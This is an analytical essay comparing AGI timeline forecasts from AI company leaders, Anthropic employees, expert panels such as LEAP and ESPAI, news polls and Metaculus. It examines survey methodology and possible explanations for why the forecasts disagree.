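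The two groups also have different expectations for the economy. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* reports that most employees expected US unemployment to exceed 12% in 2030, while most American workers expected about 8% or less. The rate was 4.2% at the time of the report. Sacher and colleagues fed people's answers into Anthropic's economic model, which gave median growth in 2030 of 17.1% a year for staff and 5.4% for the public. These growth figures depend on the model, and respondents did not forecast them directly.

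Anthropic's employees seem more cautious than its leaders. A system that met Amodei's definition of powerful AI could do nearly all the work people do at a computer, and Anthropic expected one by early 2027. Its employees, most of whom presumably work at computers, thought on average that AI would be able to do three quarters of their work by 2030. The median employee expected that AI would be able to do 95% of the work of building a new AI model by the end of 2030. Clark's date for AI that can design its own successors was two years earlier.

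## Researchers and company heads side by side in late 2026

Company heads differ from outside experts far more than Anthropic's leaders differ from its staff. In October 2026 Hassabis expected AGI within two or three years, while that spring the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) had given a date more than twenty years away.

### How LEAP works

The Forecasting Research Institute started LEAP in June 2025 and plans to question its panel about once a month until 2028. The project aims to track what computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public believe about AI, and why, according to the institute's founding paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). At launch the experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute also questions 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of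 the public.

LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can show whether individuals change their minds. ESPAI cannot, because it surveys a new sample each time. Many of LEAP's questions are also about the near future, so the institute will be able to check who was accurate. But the panel is not a sample of people who build AI, since about a third of the experts work on policy and only 20 of those from industry worked at one of five leading companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia).

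Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked its panelists for AGI dates for the first time. It defined AGI, in brief, as an affordable system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all desk work. Panelists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, then gave a date assuming this happens. The median chance was 80% among both experts and superforecasters, and the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's summary instead describes the standard as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which would be harder to meet.

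In the same round, panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on statistician Nate Silver's ten-level scale. On average, experts gave a 35% chance of level 8 (the level of electricity), 24% of level 9 (agriculture) and 11% of level 10 (the rise of humans). Levels 9 and 10 correspond roughly to transformative AI, and together they averaged 35%. The same experts' medians imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Averages and medians aren't strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that many experts think AI could transform society without meeting LEAP's definition of AGI.

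### Questions about what other panelists will say

LEAP's AGI question is about the panel's future opinion rather than directly about AI. An earlier question of this kind caused a dispute. In 2025, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each one in December 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

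titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed that these are different quantities. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. The average share she should expect is

0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% = 35%

Her best answer also depends on the scoring rule. It is 35% under the institute's rule, which scores squared errors. If the institute scored absolute errors instead, her best answer would be 20%, because that is the more likely of her two outcomes. titotal doubted that panelists worked any of this out. At least one superforecaster admitted answering as if the question were about the chance of rapid progress.

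The institute corrected the wording of its report but defended the question. It can reward accurate answers by counting the panel's votes, even if people disagree in 2030 about which description came true. Ezra Karger of the institute added that someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still usefully predict what other experts will say. titotal replied that one number can't separate a person's view of AI from their view of the panel, and suggested asking for both. Karger also pointed out that the error affected one question and none of the report's main findings.

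*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* criticizes the survey's answer choices. Panelists had only three descriptions to choose from, and even the slow one included household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. An expert who expected less than that had no suitable answer.

The AGI question avoids part of the problem because forecasters estimate the chance that a majority will agree, not the size of a vote. But they are still estimating when experts will recognise AGI. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2045, followed by five years of argument about whether it has arrived, should answer 2050. The institute's defence is also weaker here, since it can't reward anyone soon for a correct answer about the rest of the century.

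### Turning 2050 into an outright forecast

If one person held both of the experts' median views, the outright chance of AGI by a given year would be 80% of the chance that assumes arrival before 2100:

| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Outright |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The outright chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. A conditional chance of 62.5% is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so a straight line between them puts the outright median at about 2057.

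For a group, multiplying medians can give the wrong answer. Consider three invented experts:

| Expert | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| B | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| C | 30% | 50% | 15% |

The medians of the first two columns are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the median of the last column is only 19%. This mismatch would not occur if the experts who think AGI most likely also expect it soonest, because the same person would then be in the middle of every column. This seems plausible for most of the panel, so 2057 is probably close to correct, but only the individual answers could confirm it.

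### Three other groups of forecasters

In March 2025 the scientific society AAAI (2025) published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people. Of those asked, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 67% of respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* adds that 53% were from North America. The survey question covered all current AI approaches, not just the language models in that article's title.

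The 76% figure comes from a question that was not about when AGI will arrive, although people often cite it as evidence that AGI is far away. A researcher who thinks AGI needs a new idea but expects someone to have it next year would be among the 76%. Hassabis himself said in January 2026 that AGI would probably need one or two more breakthroughs.

A more recent poll gave much earlier dates. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. In total, that is 47% within two years and 66% within five, so the median answer falls between 2029 and 2031. Yet 52.4% thought AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, which again shows that researchers can doubt current methods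 and still expect AGI soon.

The poll is weak evidence of what the whole field thinks. Even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points for a result near 50%, and people who answer a news site's questions about AI risk may differ from those who don't. The poll also defined AGI loosely, as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Nearly 6% of respondents thought that superintelligence already existed, so some must have interpreted these terms very broadly.

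Metaculus updates its forecast dates continuously. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) reports that in February 2026, Metaculus users' median date was July 2033 for a general AI system and February 2028 for a "weakly general" one. By late July, the first date had moved nine months earlier, to October 2032, and the second six months later, to August 2028. The general system has to pass four tests, one of which is assembling a model car with a robot, while the weakly general system has easier tests that don't require a robot.

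### The latest dates together

| Who | When | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI researchers | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AI beats strong professionals at nearly all desk work, at limited cost | 50% by about 2057 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same as for LEAP experts | 50% by 2047 if before 2100, so later outright |
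| Metaculus users | July 2026 | AI passes four tests, including one with a robot | October 2032 |
| Cybernews respondents | October 2026 | AI matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | Middle answer 2029 to 2031 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AI has all human cognitive capabilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Amodei | February 2026 | AI surpasses Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work alone for weeks | About even odds by early 2029 |
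| Altman | February 2026 | Superintelligence | Possibly about 2028 |
| Musk | January 2026 | AI smarter than any human | End of 2027 at the latest |

Mark Zuckerberg is missing because he has given no date.

The forecasts from Amodei and the LEAP experts are the easiest to compare because both concern desk work and include probabilities. Amodei was about 90% confident of powerful AI within ten years, or by early 2036. The LEAP medians imply less than a 20% chance of AGI by then. If AI meets both definitions by early 2036, Amodei's probability for that outcome will have been at least 4.5 times the panel's. If it meets neither, the panel's probability will have been more than eight times his. Either result would be strong evidence about which forecast was better, and most disagreements about AGI won't produce such evidence within ten years.

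### Different definitions

Some of the disagreement is certainly about words. ESPAI's respondents expected the automation of every occupation to come 56 years after machines that can do every task. In Cybernews's poll, over a fifth of respondents thought AGI had already arrived. News reports add to the confusion. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* treats superintelligence and AGI as the same thing, and compares company heads' claims about superintelligence with LEAP's more general forecasts.

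Definitions don't explain the whole gap, because the dates don't get later as the event gets harder. Altman and Musk expect something harder than LEAP's AGI but give much earlier dates. Hassabis also sets a higher bar than LEAP, requiring a system that could invent a new theory of physics rather than one that only matches a very good professional. LEAP leaves out physical work, which should make its date earlier than ESPAI's, but its outright median is about 15 years later.

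Forecasts also seem to differ on concrete outcomes such as employment, so differing definitions probably don't explain all of the disagreement. Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Later that year, the median LEAP expert expected white-collar employment in the United States to grow by 2% by 2030. Past trends pointed to 6.8%, so the experts expected AI or something else to slow hiring, but not to cause losses like those Amodei described. Amodei was warning of a possibility, not giving a median forecast, but he and the experts still seem to have very different futures in mind. Sarma and colleagues likewise conclude that definitions explain some of the disagreement but leave a substantial part unexplained.

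### Answers that have gone out of date

ESPAI's date of 2042 comes from answers given in December 2024, and the AAAI report predates most of today's programming agents. Cybernews's poll is the newest of the group and gives the earliest dates.

ESPAI's date for HLMI moved five years earlier in the 14 months between its last two rounds. As a rough estimate of the delay's effect, the same pace would have moved the date another eight years earlier by October 2026, to 2034. That would close more than half of the gap with Hassabis's date, but the researchers' date would still be at least five years later than his.

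LEAP's results don't fit this explanation well. The panel answered 16 months after ESPAI's respondents and still gave a later date. Its members also hadn't changed their minds much in the previous nine months, although AI had improved quickly. Among people who answered the question about AI's impact both times, the experts' expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of the panelists stayed within one level of their earlier forecast.

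If the gap is mainly due to old answers, LEAP's experts should move most of the way to the company heads' forecasts when asked again after the events of autumn 2026. Their forecasts moved slowly up to May, which suggests they would move only part of the way.

### Inside knowledge

Company heads see new models before outsiders do and know how much those models help their own researchers. If this explains why they expect transformative AI so early, outsiders who get the same access should start to predict earlier dates too.

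Four researchers from METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's work. In November 2026, they concluded that AI capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed most of the increase to AI itself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that access mattered because someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had been steady apart from one jump, but the results of unreleased models contradict that.

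Several forecasters then moved their dates earlier. Kokotajlo, quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), said the intelligence explosion would apparently happen in 2027 "after all". In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought it somewhat less likely than not that AI would be able to take over AI research in 2027, and warned that some people were now overreacting.

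This is the best evidence that inside knowledge matters, but outsiders cannot check it properly. Anthropic removed the most important data from the published report, saying that competitors could use them. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, agreed that the debate needed far more concrete evidence. METR needs Anthropic's permission to do such work, and Mother Jones reports that critics doubt whether METR can act as an independent check.

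The people who changed their forecasts were hardly typical outsiders either. Most had worried about advanced AI for years, and Paul Christiano, one of the most alarmed, sits on OpenAI's board. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic and OpenAI had already said publicly that their research was speeding up, so the report contained little that was new, at least to him. Part of the gap may therefore come from how much people trust the companies' public statements rather than from what the companies keep secret.

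If people in the industry knew something that justified early dates, LEAP's industry panelists should expect faster progress than its academics. The institute compared the forecasts of LEAP's four expert groups (computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists) in pairs on each question from the first three rounds. The groups' forecasts were much the same. Only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20.

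That result is evidence against a general difference between industry and academia, but only weak evidence about the leading companies. Only 20 of the 76 industry panelists came from those companies, so even a large difference in their views might not show up in the group's median. Other evidence suggests that their views do differ. In Field and colleagues' interviews, academics were more sceptical of explosive progress than company researchers, and Anthropic's staff expected far more from AI by 2030 than technical workers elsewhere. Neither finding shows whether the staff have better information or just different opinions.

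### Commercial incentive

Company heads need investors to pay for data centres, and investors will invest more if they think AGI is close. Fortune (2025) reports that many researchers regard the companies' claims as marketing, and that such predictions help justify hundreds of billions of dollars in spending. Predicting an early date can also attract staff and get governments' attention.

If this explanation is right, company heads should give earlier dates than equally informed people with nothing to sell, and they should replace each missed deadline with one about as far off, instead of allowing more time. Musk fits the second prediction well, since his date has stayed one to two years away. Hassabis and Amodei fit it less well. Hassabis's earlier forecasts of five to ten years have not yet reached their deadlines, and in 2026 Amodei admitted that his date might slip.

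The first prediction does worse, because people with little or nothing to sell have given similar dates. Kokotajlo runs a non-profit and thinks the technology may kill everyone. Metaculus users gain nothing from early dates, and their median of 2032 is much closer to the company heads' dates than to LEAP's. Incentives can also favour a late date. LeCun's new company is betting that language models will not lead to human-level AI, so its investors have a reason to hope his rivals are wrong.

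Incentives probably affect company heads' public confidence more than their beliefs. A chief executive who privately thinks AGI has a 30% chance of arriving by 2029 can say it "could" arrive by then without lying, and a newspaper may report that as a prediction. Testing this would require comparing what company heads say in public with what they tell their boards, and records of those board discussions are private.

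### People who already believed

Someone who thought AGI was a century away would be unlikely to found a company to build it. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* made a similar point about people who work on AI safety. Those who expect AGI to be distant have less reason to join the field, so a survey of its leaders will miss many of the sceptics.

If this explanation is right, the gap should be older than the companies' success, and it is. People working on AGI already gave earlier dates than others in both AI Impacts' collection of predictions and Müller and Bostrom's poll, and almost none of them had secret models or billions of dollars at stake. Legg's date has hardly changed since 2011.

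Selection also affects who is in the group that gives later dates. Academics who expected AGI soon had good reasons to join a leading company, where ESPAI is less likely to reach them.

But selection cannot explain why a person's date moves, as Hassabis's did during 2026. It also does not show who is right, because people who joined a project early because they believed in it may have been biased or may have understood the technology better than their colleagues.

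Selection is the best supported of the five explanations because it accounts for a gap between the two groups that existed before the other four could have had much effect. It probably caused the original gap, and the companies' private information, and perhaps their interests, may have widened it since.

### Benchmarks and jobs

None of these explanations shows which group is closer to the truth, but LEAP's shorter-term forecasts offer some evidence. Late in 2025, the panel's median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

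That result is less impressive than it sounds. The set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader of the institute's article pointed out that the four best earlier models had solved only one each, but three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two problems to those that AI systems had already solved.

However, two other results point the same way. In 2025, only 23% of LEAP's experts expected AI to master FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2030. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, had declared the hardest tier saturated. In the spring of 2026, the median expert predicted that AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of the year. A model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The median expert expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks in 2030, but if the length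 of task AI can complete doubles every four months, it would have reached eight hours by about the end of October 2026.

The experts who gave these forecasts underestimated AI, as did those in the 2022 tournament, so bad luck on one test probably doesn't explain the error. If they have underestimated how fast AI is progressing, their date for AGI is probably too late as well.

The main reply is again that success on benchmarks does not mean AI can do a job. Naam supports this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* by comparing forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google released on how their own staff use AI. The length of real research tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend had predicted.

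Naam's evidence bears more directly on AGI than a programming score does, because LEAP's definition concerns occupations. But it covers only a few months, and staff may give AI harder or less clearly defined tasks as it improves, which would hide some of the progress. It also comes from different companies than METR's report. Anthropic has not published comparable data, so its research could be speeding up as METR describes while OpenAI's agents still struggle with ordinary projects. METR's estimate of a doubled pace relies on scores from well-specified tests, so it does not show that AI is learning to do whole jobs twice as fast.
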